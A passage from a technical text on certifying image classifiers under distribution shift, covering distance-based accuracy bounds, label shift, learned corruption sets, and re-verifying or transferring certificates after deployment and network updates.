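The networks that recognised most familiar images tended to miss most unfamiliar ones, and vice versa. PriorNet certified only 3.7% of house numbers as unfamiliar, while PostNet certified nearly all of them but also three quarters of the familiar CIFAR-10 images. After training with random noise, PriorNet certified 98% of CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar. The other three networks achieved a better balance with this training, but still certified 30% to 40% of CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar.

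A guarantee may also cover only one of a detector's two types of error. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector that keeps learning while in use and has a certified limit on false alarms (familiar inputs flagged as unfamiliar). In a stress test, an attacker moved each unfamiliar input towards the most similar familiar one. The limit held at every attack strength, and false alarms became slightly rarer, but the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

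## When a verification result holds for another distribution

A robustness certificate for a single image remains valid even if the distribution of images later changes, but certified accuracy measured on one distribution applies to another only under an assumption about how the two are related.

Certified accuracy can fall to zero if the correct labels change while the images stay the same. Suppose a network grades retinal scans, and every prediction is correct and certified. If the hospital then moves every grade one step up its scale, the certificates still hold, but every prediction is wrong. Unlabelled scans can't reveal this drift. *Available Guardrails* (2026) makes the same point about a text classifier that may decline to answer. Reweighting by the inputs corrects nothing when their distribution stays the same and only the right answers change. After a 5% change, recalibrating with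 new labels restored the classifier's precision to 0.913, but it answered only about half as many requests as before. After a 10% change, recalibration made it decline every request.

P is the old distribution of labelled images, Q is the new one, and CA_P(ε) and CA_Q(ε) are the true certified accuracies on them at budget ε. A measured accuracy has to be reduced by its sampling error before it is used in any of the bounds.

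### Images from a new source

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of labelled images. The images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε form one such set, so

CA_Q(ε) ≥ CA_P(ε) − TV(P, Q)

If certified accuracy is 60% and the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.1, certified accuracy on the new distribution is at least 50%. For example, a wildlife project might add a camera that supplies 10% of all images, while the other 90% come from the same distribution as before. The distance is then at most 0.1. A direct calculation gives a slightly higher bound of 0.9 × 60% = 54%, which holds even if the network fails on every image from the new camera.

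The distance has to be measured between the distributions of labelled images. In the hospital example, the distribution of the scans doesn't change, but the total variation distance between the labelled distributions is 1.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the Hellinger distance H between two distributions P and Q. H² is 1 minus the sum of √(P(z) · Q(z)) over all labelled images z, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The paper's theorem uses the mean and variance of a loss on P to give an upper limit on the mean loss on every Q within a chosen distance of P. The loss only has to be bounded, and the method doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it works for large ImageNet classifiers.

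The loss can be the ordinary error, in which case the theorem bounds accuracy. It can also be 1 for every image that is not both correctly classified and certified, and 0 otherwise. The theorem then bounds certified accuracy, and the formula simplifies to

CA_Q(ε) ≥ cos²(arccos √CA_P(ε) + arccos(1 − H²))

as long as the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees. Starting from 60%, this guarantees 45.9% at a distance of 0.1, 32.1% at 0.2 and 2.6% at 0.5. At about 0.61 the guarantee reaches zero.

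The more complicated formula improves little on the total variation bound. A Hellinger distance of 0.1 means the total variation distance is at most 0.141, and subtracting 14.1 percentage points from 60% also gives 45.9%.

Weber and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version that allows for errors in the estimated mean and variance of the loss. The Hellinger distance is still an assumption. Comparing a continuous distribution directly with the collected photographs always gives a distance of 1, the maximum, because the photographs are a finite sample.

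Both distances also reach 1 when a small, barely noticeable change affects every image. For example, if a new camera prints the date in the corner and the old one didn't, the two distributions have no image in common, so neither bound guarantees anything.

### Changed class frequencies

If only the class frequencies change, each class keeps its certified accuracy, and the new overall figure is an exact weighted average,

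CA_Q(ε) = Σ q(y) · CA_y(ε)

where q(y) is the new frequency of class y and CA_y(ε) is the certified accuracy on images of that class. With rates of 80% and 40% in two classes, certified accuracy is 60% if the classes are equally common and 48% if their shares are 20% and 80%. It can't fall below 40% whatever the frequencies are.

The general bounds are much weaker for the same drift. Its total variation distance is 0.3, so that bound guarantees only 30%, and its Hellinger distance is 0.227, so that bound guarantees 28.6%. Knowing the kind of drift raises the guarantee by 18 percentage points in this example.

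Error rates commonly differ widely between classes. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ResNet-50 with an average error of about 24% on ImageNet had about 80% error on some classes. Its certified accuracy on those classes is at most about 20%, so its overall certified accuracy could be far below the published average in a deployment where those classes are frequent.

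Randomized smoothing can widen these differences. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 result that smoothing shrinks decision regions and makes accuracy less equal across classes. For example, if images are single numbers and one class occupies an interval of width σ, only 38% of the noisy copies of the image at the interval's centre fall inside it. If a single other class surrounds the interval, that class wins the vote even at the centre.

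The new class frequencies can be estimated without labeling the new photographs. Suppose a network answers "bear" for 90% of bear photographs and 20% of all others. If it answers "bear" for 34% of the new photographs, and q is the share of bears among them, then 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34, so q is 0.2. This calculation fails if the bears also look different in the new photographs.

Zhang and colleagues prepare the network for label drift during training. Their method repeatedly shifts weight towards the classes with the highest loss, keeping the class weights within a set distance of the training frequencies, and trains the network on the reweighted data. This lowers the loss on unfavourable class mixtures but doesn't produce a certificate.

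A system that can decline to answer can also correct for known frequencies by answering less often. In the text experiment of *Available Guardrails*, precision fell to 0.753 when 30% of requests were outside the classifier's scope. Reweighting with the exact frequencies restored it to 0.935, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests.

### Images that have moved

A certificate with radius R at image x covers every image within R of x. If a new image x′ lies at distance d from x, the ball of radius R − d around x′ is inside the ball that the certificate covers. Moving an image by d therefore reduces its certified radius by at most d.

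The two-pixel classifier with the score 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 has a maximum-norm radius of 0.25 at (0.6, 0.3). Moving the image by 0.1 to x′ = (0.5, 0.4) lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.6 and the radius to 0.15, the largest drop in radius that a move of this size can cause. Moving the original image the same distance to (0.7, 0.2) raises the radius to 0.35.

A verifier rerun at x′ may prove a radius smaller than R − d, for instance because it reaches its time limit, but the old certificate still guarantees R − d there. Lipschitz certificates and the exact smoothing formula avoid this problem because moving the image by d reduces their radii by at most d.

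For a whole distribution, pair each new image with an old one that has the same label, and let w be the mean distance between the two. By Markov's inequality, at most a share w/d of the images can have moved by d or more. All others lose less than d of their radius, so for any d up to ε,

CA_Q(ε − d) ≥ CA_P(ε) − w/d

Suppose certified accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.5 and images move by 0.02 on average. At most 10% of the images can have moved by 0.2 or more, so certified accuracy is at least 50% at a budget of 0.3. If no image has moved by more than 0.2, certified accuracy at 0.3 is at least 60%.

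We can choose d freely, and the best choice depends on the whole curve of certified accuracy. Suppose certified accuracy on the old distribution is 63% at a budget of 0.4, 60% at 0.5 and 52% at 0.7. For a budget of 0.3 on the new distribution, the guaranteed accuracy is then 43% with d = 0.1, 50% with d = 0.2 and 47% with d = 0.4. With d = 0.5, the old figure of 60% at 0.5 also guarantees an ordinary accuracy of 56% on the new distribution.

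The average certified radius falls by at most w. A misclassified image already counts as zero, and the radius of every other image shrinks by at most the distance the image has moved.

Drift often changes class frequencies and images together. One can then reweight the class rates by the new frequencies, then subtract the effect of the image movement. Suppose the class rates of 80% and 40% apply at a budget of 0.5. If the class shares shift to 20% and 80%, reweighting gives 48%, and the movement in the example above reduces the guarantee to 38% at a budget of 0.3.

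### How far ordinary corruptions move an image

These bounds are useful only if the movement is smaller than the certified radius. The table gives calculated distances for some changes to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1.

| Change | Euclidean distance | Maximum-norm distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every value raised by one brightness step | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | 0.55 | about 0.036 |
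| One pixel wrong by 0.5 in all three colours | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Every value raised by 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Contrast halved, for values with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a range from 0 to 1 around a mean of 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |

A smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 that gives the same answer on 99.9% of noisy copies has a Euclidean radius of 1.55. The largest maximum-norm budget in common use on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.031. The first change in the table is well within both limits. The noise and the single faulty pixel are within the Euclidean radius but outside the maximum-norm budget. The last two changes are far outside both, so the movement bound gives no guarantee for them.

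The Euclidean comparison is worse for larger images. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and raising each by one brightness step moves the image a distance of 1.52. Nobody could see this change, but it is almost as large as the radius of 1.55.

A classifier can stay robust on a shifted distribution even when the bound guarantees nothing. Sun, Mehra and colleagues measured a drop of only 5% in the average certified radius on brightened CIFAR-10 images. The bound has to cover the worst direction of movement, but brightening an image rarely moves it straight towards a decision boundary.

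Distance in pixel space is therefore a poor measure of changes in weather or lighting. A better measure would count a moderate change in brightness as small, however many pixels it affects.

### Random inputs and Wasserstein shifts

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest mean distance over all ways of pairing their members, so it is the best possible value of w. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, certify accuracy for every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance. They can measure this distance in pixels or in the settings of an image transformation, such as a rotation of all hues.

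Their classifier changes each image at random, once, and returns the network's answer for the changed image. It takes no majority vote. Let ψ(d) be an upper bound on the total variation distance between the random versions of two images a distance d apart. The accuracy of the randomized classifier then changes by at most ψ(w). The proof has three steps:

1. Pair each old image with a new one that has the same label, so that the mean distance is at most w.
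2. For one pair at distance d, the probability of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(d), since the random versions of the two images largely overlap.
3. Average over all pairs. If ψ is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the function is

ψ(w) = 2Φ(w/(2σ)) − 1

With σ = 0.5 in pixel space, a mean movement of 0.1 lowers the guarantee by at most 8.0 percentage points, and a mean movement of 0.5 lowers it by up to 38.3. A movement of 5.5, as in the brightness example, again leaves no meaningful guarantee.

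Computing the certificate takes little work:

1. Draw a labelled test image and change it at random.
2. Record whether the network classifies the changed image correctly.
3. Repeat this many times, and calculate a lower confidence limit for the accuracy.
4. Subtract ψ(w).

Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 draws and a confidence level of 99.9%, which took about 25 seconds per model. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so most draws must have reused one with new random changes. The confidence level therefore accounts for the random changes but not fully for the choice of test images.

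The results are much stronger for colour changes than for pixel changes. Kumar and colleagues describe a colour shift with one number per colour channel. Raising a number by 1 doubles the intensity of that channel before the image is rescaled. With σ = 10 on this scale, an average shift of size 1 lowers accuracy by at most 4.0 percentage points, even though it can change an image drastically in pixel space.

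For some transformations, the random change can erase the shift completely. If the classifier rotates all hues by a random angle, chosen uniformly from the full circle, an image and its hue-shifted version produce the same distribution of random images. ψ is then zero, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 is guaranteed to be at least 87.9% under any hue shift. Keeping one colour channel at random and setting the others to zero similarly guaranteed at least 87.1% under any colour shift. This approach suits only shifts in features that the classifier can do without, because the random change discards that information.

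This guarantee concerns the randomized classifier's accuracy, which differs from certified accuracy. Suppose a network correctly classifies 60% of the noisy copies of every image at σ = 0.5. Its randomized accuracy is 60%, but no image has a smoothing radius above 0.13. Another network might correctly classify every noisy copy of 60% of the images and no copies of the rest. Its randomized accuracy is also 60%, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 can be 60% too. The certificates of Kumar and colleagues don't distinguish these two networks.

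The certificates cover an attacker who changes some images a lot and others not at all, provided the average change stays within the limit. The usual certified accuracy applies the same limit to each image, so it gives no direct guarantee against such an attacker.

The theorem also applies in the other direction, from altered training images to clean test images. Some methods add small changes to a data set's images to make it useless for training. A user who trains a randomized classifier on such data can measure its accuracy on held-out altered images. With σ = 0.4 and changes of Euclidean size 0.1, accuracy on clean images is at most 10 points lower than this measured accuracy. The guarantee requires the publisher of the data to alter each image independently, and Kumar and colleagues modified an existing attack to meet this condition.

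The theorem does not cover two kinds of drift. Kumar and colleagues set the distance between images with different labels to infinity, so any change in class frequencies makes the Wasserstein distance infinite. The distance is also infinite if the images change in a way that the chosen transformation cannot produce, so a certificate for hue shifts does not cover fog.

### Bounds on the average loss

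An older line of work bounds the average loss under drift. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, consider every distribution within a Wasserstein ball and replace the limit on movement with a penalty. If moving an image from x to x′ costs c(x, x′) and the mean cost is w, then for any penalty γ ≥ 0,

mean loss on Q ≤ γ · w + mean over P of max [loss(x′) − γ · c(x, x′)]

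where the maximum is over all images x′ and the label stays the same. This follows from adding and subtracting γ · c(x, x′) for each pair. The difficulty is the maximum, which an attack can only approximate from below. Sinha and colleagues require a smooth loss, for which a large enough penalty leaves a single peak that gradient ascent can find.

Weber and colleagues note that the certificate is practical only for small networks with a known limit on how fast their slope changes. ReLU networks have no such limit, because their slope jumps wherever a unit switches on. In Weber and colleagues' comparison of earlier methods, MNIST is the largest data set on which anyone had used the certificate.

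A bound on the loss gives a weaker bound on accuracy. When a classifier mislabels an image, it assigns the true class a probability of at most one half, so the logistic loss on that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the mean loss on the new distribution is at most 0.30, then at most 0.30/0.69 = 43% of images are misclassified, and accuracy is at least 57%. This calculation does not give a certified radius for any image.

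Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose a simpler bound that uses the output of a verifier. If the loss changes at a rate of at most L as the image moves, their theorem is

mean loss on Q ≤ mean loss on P + w · L

The result is stated for covariate drift, in which the images change but the rule that assigns labels doesn't. The proof fails in that setting because it moves an image from x to x′ while keeping the label probabilities of x.

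A small example shows the mistake in the theorem. Suppose images with brightness 0.49 are always labelled "dark" and images with brightness 0.51 are always labelled "bright". The old data are 99% dark and 1% bright, and the new data are 1% dark and 99% bright. The labelling rule is the same, and the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images is only 0.0196. A classifier that always answers "dark" has a constant output, so L is zero. The theorem therefore bounds its error on the new data at 1%, but the true error is 99%.

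The bound holds if every image keeps its label when it moves. The other movement bounds also need this condition, which an unchanged labelling rule does not guarantee. The condition is plausible for small movements when the classes are well separated. Yang and colleagues found that differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are at least 0.212 apart. If the same gap held between old and new images, an image that moved less than 0.212 would always keep its label.

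The table compares what these methods guarantee.

| Method | Assumption about the drift | Quantity it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | limited Hellinger distance | mean of any bounded loss, including the error rate or the share of images without a correct certified prediction |
| Kumar and colleagues | limited mean movement, labels preserved | accuracy of a classifier with random inputs |
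| Sinha and colleagues | limited mean cost of movement | mean of a smooth loss |
| Gokavarapu and colleagues | limited mean movement, labels preserved | mean loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | limited change in class frequencies | no certificate, lower loss through training |

### Certificates for blur and other corruptions

A certificate can also cover a family of changes to each image, such as all blurs up to a given strength. If 70% of test images have a correct prediction that is certified up to strength 0.3, accuracy is at least 70% on any distribution made by blurring the same kind of images by up to 0.3. This holds however the blur strengths are distributed and however far the blur moves an image in pixel space.

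Smoothing over the severity of an image change is straightforward when two changes of the same type in a row are equivalent to one change of that type. Two shifts of an image combine into one shift, and two Gaussian blurs into one stronger blur. Pixelation and zoom blur lack this property.

*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying et al., 2022) handles such corruptions by training a second network to imitate them. This network encodes the image and the severity separately, adds the two codes and turns the sum into a corrupted image. *GSmooth* adds noise to the severity and to the summed code. The certified severity then has the same form as an ordinary smoothing radius, divided by a factor that is at least 1 and grows with the mismatch between the rates at which the two codes change.

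The proof applies to the corruption that the second network produces. Hao and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of that network's approximation error and conclude that the error is negligible in practice. That conclusion depends on how well the network fits the simulated corruption, and a simulated blur may still differ from the blur of a real lens.

### Shifts learned from pairs of images

Changes such as snow or different lighting have no simple formula, but a generative model can learn them from examples. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) trains such a model on pairs of images of the same content before and after a change. The generator takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called the latent code, and produces a changed version of x. Varying z within a ball of radius δ gives a set of changed images, which can replace the usual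 ball of pixel changes.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) verifies classifiers on these sets by connecting the generator to the classifier and treating the two as one network with input z. The verifier must then prove that the answer is correct for every z in the ball.

The last layer of an image generator usually consists of sigmoid functions, smooth S-shaped curves that keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. Most exact verifiers handle only functions made of straight pieces. For CIFAR-10, the generator has 3,072 sigmoids, and replacing them all with many short line segments would make the problem too large. Wu and colleagues add detail only where the proof needs it:

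1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Try to prove the property for this simplified network. If the proof succeeds, it also holds for the real one.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample that the verifier returns and check it on the real network. If it is a real misclassification, stop.
4. If it is an artefact of the simplification, add a bound with two line segments at some of the sigmoids where the counterexample is inconsistent, and return to step 2.

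The first round adds at most 30 such bounds, and the limit doubles in each later round. On the smallest MNIST networks, this raised the average proven radius from 0.139 to 0.157.

The table gives the number of images, out of 100 that the network classified correctly, for which the verifier found a proof within 20 minutes.

| Data set and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
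| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Rotation was the hardest change for the verifier at δ = 0.1, and shear, which slants the digit, was the hardest at the two larger values. For shear, the number of certified images dropped from 76 to 4 when δ rose from 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the other 96 images may be robust, since timeouts are recorded as failures in the table. The shear task later became a benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

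Accuracy on shifted images was a poor predictor of the share that could be certified. Wu and colleagues compared two training methods that had similar accuracy on generated sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%. At δ = 0.1, the verifier certified 37.0% of correctly classified images for the first and 73.8% for the second. Training on examples of the shear did best, with 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% certified.

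The values of δ are hard to interpret. The ball is centred on the average change that the generator predicts for an image, not on the unaltered image. The generator is trained on the assumption that the latent code is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in the units of δ. If the code is a single number, 8% of changes lie within 0.1 of the centre and 38% within 0.5. These shares are smaller for longer codes. A certificate at δ = 0.1 therefore covers only a small part of the variation the generator learned.

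Wong and Kolter measured this coverage for a generator trained on 12 severe CIFAR-10 corruptions. A radius of 3.9 contained the codes of half the corrupted images, and 10.2 contained three quarters. The two generators have different scales, but the gap between 0.5 and 3.9 suggests that verification covers much less than the full range of a real corruption.

Covering the full range would also make the guarantee pessimistic. A network adversarially trained on the learned set classified 90.3% of ordinary corrupted images correctly, but only 55.6% when an attack chose the worst code within a radius of 10.2. Certified accuracy at that radius therefore could not exceed 55.6% for this network.

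The guarantee also depends on whether the generated images match real ones. Wong and Kolter test this by searching the learned set for the closest match to each real changed image. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the mean error was 0.005. If this is the mean squared error per pixel value, the closest match would typically be about 3.9 away from the real image in Euclidean distance. That would be more than twice the smoothing radius of 1.55, so a proof for the generated image wouldn't extend to the real one.

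Wong and Kolter also proved that a generator with a low enough training loss has, within a limited radius, a close match for each real change. In practice, the loss may not get that low. The training pairs can also be hard to collect, because someone has to record the same scene under both conditions. For lighting, they used an existing collection of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions.

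Applying a learned certificate to a new distribution requires an estimate of β, the share of new images that lie outside the learned sets. If 70% of test images have a correct prediction certified over their whole set, accuracy on the new distribution is at least 70% − β, provided the underlying scenes and their labels haven't changed. If β is 10%, accuracy is at least 60%.

A failed proof can help improve the generator. Wu and colleagues suggest inspecting the counterexamples, because an unrealistic one points to a fault in the generator, not the classifier. A successful proof leaves no counterexamples to inspect, so it can't reveal faults in this way. For example, if the generator never learned to produce heavy snow, the verifier will never return a counterexample that shows it.

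## Keeping a guarantee current after deployment

After release, the images change and someone may redefine the classes, and either change can make the published certified accuracy wrong. Engineers also usually modify the network, which voids the existing certificates even if the new network is more accurate.

| Event | Existing certificates | Published certified accuracy | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
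| New images, no drift | valid for the old images | still a fair estimate | nothing |
| Drifted images | valid for the old images | out of date | certify and label a new sample |
| New class definitions | valid | out of date | relabel the test set |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | void | out of date | rerun the verifier |
| New normalisation statistics | void | out of date | rerun the verifier |
| Quantisation or pruning | void | out of date | rerun the verifier or transfer the proofs |
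| New chip, software library or number format | unproved for the new computation | usually close | check the rounding errors |

New class definitions require the least computation to handle. If the operator has stored each test image's prediction and certified radius, they need only the new labels to recalculate certified accuracy. The verifier has to run again only on images without a stored radius, such as those it skipped because the network misclassified them under the old labels.

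Updates to normalisation statistics can invalidate a guarantee, and they are easy to overlook. Many networks rescale their internal values using a mean and a standard deviation from the training data, and some systems update these two numbers from live images to cope with drift. Suppose haze halves the contrast, and the two-pixel classifier with the score 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 now doubles each pixel's distance from 0.5 before computing the score. The score becomes 6x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.5. At (0.6, 0.3) it rises from 1.0 to 1.5, but a change of size ε can now lower it by 8ε instead of 4ε, so the radius falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The image (0.4, 0.5) is only 0.2 away, within the old radius, but the adapted classifier labels it "dark".

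Some systems recalculate the statistics for each batch of images. The prediction for one image then depends on the others in its batch, and a certificate that allows for changes to only that image doesn't cover the effect of changing the others.

### Certifying images as they arrive

Each new image needs its own certificate, so Wei and Liu (2021) propose, in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, verifying the network around the current image, such as a video frame, before the system acts on the prediction. Verifying this way is slow, so they reuse work from the previous step. The verifier keeps its old division into cases, skips any case whose new input range lies inside the old one, and recalculates the rest. They report speed-ups of up to 100 times.

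This approach works better for a still camera than a moving one. If a new frame differs from the last by 0.01 under the maximum norm, its certified radius shrinks by only 0.01. But when an edge moves across a pixel, that pixel can change by 0.5, which is too much for the old certificate to cover the new frame.

### Re-verification step by step

An operator can check certified accuracy on live images as follows:

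1. Fix the network version, the perturbation budget, the verifier's time limit and the lowest acceptable certified accuracy in advance.
2. Draw images at random from the period in question. Images that users complained about would bias the result.
3. Run the verifier on all of them.
4. Ask annotators to label the certified images without showing them the predictions, and have a second person check the labels.
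5. Divide the number of certified and correct images by the size of the whole sample, and calculate the confidence interval.
6. Compare the interval with the acceptable level.

Step 4 reduces labeling work because an uncertified image counts as a failure whatever its label. At a certification rate of 65%, only 481 of 740 sampled images need labels.

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 images are enough to estimate certified accuracy to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. If 430 of them are certified and correct, the estimate is 58.1%, with an interval from 53.1% to 63.1%. If the acceptable level is 55%, this sample can't show whether the network meets it. With 3,000 images and the same estimate, the interval would start at 55.6% and the network would pass. An operator who only wants to rule out a low value can use a one-sided limit, which needs about 600 images for the same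 five-point margin.

Repeated checks need larger samples. If an operator runs twelve monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the year can reach 46%. Keeping that yearly chance below 5% takes about 1,240 images per check. Rare classes need separate samples, since a class that makes up 1% of the traffic supplies only about seven images in a sample of 740.

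Certification often takes little computing time. Sun, Mao and Vechev measured 14 seconds per certificate for a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier. At that rate, 740 images take just under three hours on one graphics card. But exact verifiers can take minutes per image.

### What an operator can track without labels

An operator can track the certification rate on thousands of images a day. Certified accuracy can't exceed this rate, so if the rate falls to 52% and the minimum acceptable certified accuracy is 55%, the network has failed the requirement, subject to sampling error.

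A steady certification rate is weak evidence that a guarantee still holds, because certified accuracy can fall while the rate stays the same. Suppose a network certifies 650 of 1,000 images in summer and classifies 600 of those correctly. In winter it again certifies 650, but it now mistakes many huskies in snow for wolves and classifies only 450 correctly. Certified accuracy has fallen from 60% to 45%. The certification rate can even rise during drift, because some networks give unfamiliar images larger certified radii than familiar ones.

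Other signals help decide when to collect labels. A change in the distribution of radii or in the frequency of each predicted class suggests that the images have changed. A second, separately trained network can reveal some errors. If the two disagree on 10% of images, at least one of them is wrong on each of those, so their error rates add up to at least 10%. Cases where both networks make the same mistake go undetected, and so does a change in the class definitions.

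### When a network labels its successor's data

Because labels are expensive, operators may let the deployed network label new images and then train the next version on those labels. Drift causes the network to mislabel more of the images, and training on the wrong labels makes the next version less accurate on drifted data.

In a hypothetical example, each image is a single brightness value, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes from "dark" to "bright" at 0.5. The network has learned this boundary. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, it certifies every image outside the range 0.45 to 0.55, so its certification rate and certified accuracy are both 90%.

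The conditions then drift, and the correct boundary falls by 0.1 in each round. The current network labels the new images, and its successor learns those labels exactly. The engineers test the successor on other images that the current network labelled.

| Round | Correct boundary | Learned boundary | Certification rate | Certified accuracy on pseudo-labels | True certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
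| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 65% |

In round 1, the network mislabels the images between 0.4 and 0.5. Half of them already had no certificate, so certified accuracy falls by only five points. After that, it falls by ten points per round. The engineers still measure 90% each round because the training and test labels contain the same errors. Adding the original training set doesn't help, since the network would learn the old boundary from those labels too.

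Engineers might try to clean the pseudo-labels by keeping only images with a certificate. This lowers the share of wrong labels from 10% to 5.6% in round 1, but only from 30% to 27.8% in round 3, because most of the mislabelled images by then lie far from the learned boundary. If they filter the test images the same way, the measured certified accuracy rises to 100%.

The successful pseudo-label experiments of Carmon and colleagues avoided this loop because their labelling classifier was accurate on the extra images and they tested the final network on human labels. In the example, checking the labels of 50 random images would have a 99.5% chance of exposing the problem in round 1, because the network made no errors before the drift. A real network makes errors even without drift, so detecting an increase takes hundreds of labels.

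### Deriving a new certificate from an old one

After an update, an engineer can sometimes calculate the new certificate from the old one and a limit on how much the network has changed. If no class score changes by more than τ anywhere within the perturbation budget, the winning score falls by at most τ and the runner-up rises by at most τ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2τ. Any image with a proven margin above 2τ keeps its certificate. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses such a limit to extend a proof from a pruned network, which is easier to verify, to the original.

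In the two-pixel example, suppose compression changes the weights from (3, −1) to (2.9, −1.1). For the input (0.6, 0.3) and a budget of 0.1, the old proof guarantees a score of at least 0.6. The update lowers the score by 0.1 · x₁ + 0.1 · x₂, which is at most 0.11 within the budget, so the new score is at least 0.49. A full recalculation gives a minimum of 0.51.

The limit τ has to hold for every image within the budget, so comparing the two networks on test images doesn't establish it. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies a weaker property, that a compressed network's output stays close to the original's on at least a stated share of the inputs in a region. The method also handles pruned networks, by replacing each missing unit with one that always outputs zero. The certificate is useful for estimating how often the two networks differ under random variation, but an attacker can search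 for the exceptions.

Randomized smoothing can make do with a statistical comparison, because its certificate depends only on the share of noisy copies that receive the top class. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, measure how often the old and the new network disagree on noisy copies of an image. If p_A is the old lower bound on the top class's share and ζ is an upper bound on the disagreement, the new radius is

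R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ)

provided p_A − ζ is at least one half. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.90 and ζ = 0.01, the radius falls from 1.28 to 1.23.

The method saves time because a probability near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near one half. According to the paper, estimating a probability to within half a percentage point takes 41,500 samples when the true value is 0.05 and 216,900 when it is 0.5. Storing weights as 8-bit integers changed few predictions, with an average ζ of 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet.

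The subtraction greatly reduces the radius when nearly all copies get the same label. With p_A = 0.999, the same ζ of 0.01 would reduce the radius from 3.09 to 2.29. The method therefore samples the new network directly when p_A is above a threshold of about 0.99.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the method certified an 8-bit network in 0.71 hours, while certifying from scratch to the same average radius took 2.91 hours. On ImageNet, it was only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as certifying from scratch. After 20% of an ImageNet network's weights were pruned, it was slower than certifying from scratch at two of the three noise levels. The method also needs the old network's predictions and the random seeds for the noise. The failure probabilities of its two estimates add up to 0.002 per certificate.

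### Using an old proof as a guide

Other methods construct a complete new proof and use the old one only to speed up the search. A poor guess based on the old proof makes the search slower but can't produce a false certificate.

Branch-and-bound verifiers use much of their computation to find which ReLUs to split. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save the tree of splits from the old proof, remove the splits that helped little and start the new proof from the resulting cases. In their small worked example, the original proof took nine bound calculations. The new proof took five when it started from the original's final cases, and three when an unhelpful split was also removed. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method was 2.4 times as fast on average. The updated network must have the same architecture, and the method works best when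 the weights have changed little.

A verifier can also save intermediate results as templates. A template is a set of values at an inner layer for which the verifier has already proved that the later layers give the right answer. If the bounds for a new problem fall inside the template at that layer, the proof is complete. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, transferred proofs to quantised and pruned networks and verified them up to 4.1 times as fast.

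A template stays valid after an update that changes only the layers before it, but the verifier has to prove it again if later layers change. When only the last layer changes, Wei and Liu's method keeps the bounds for all earlier layers and recalculates only those for the last.

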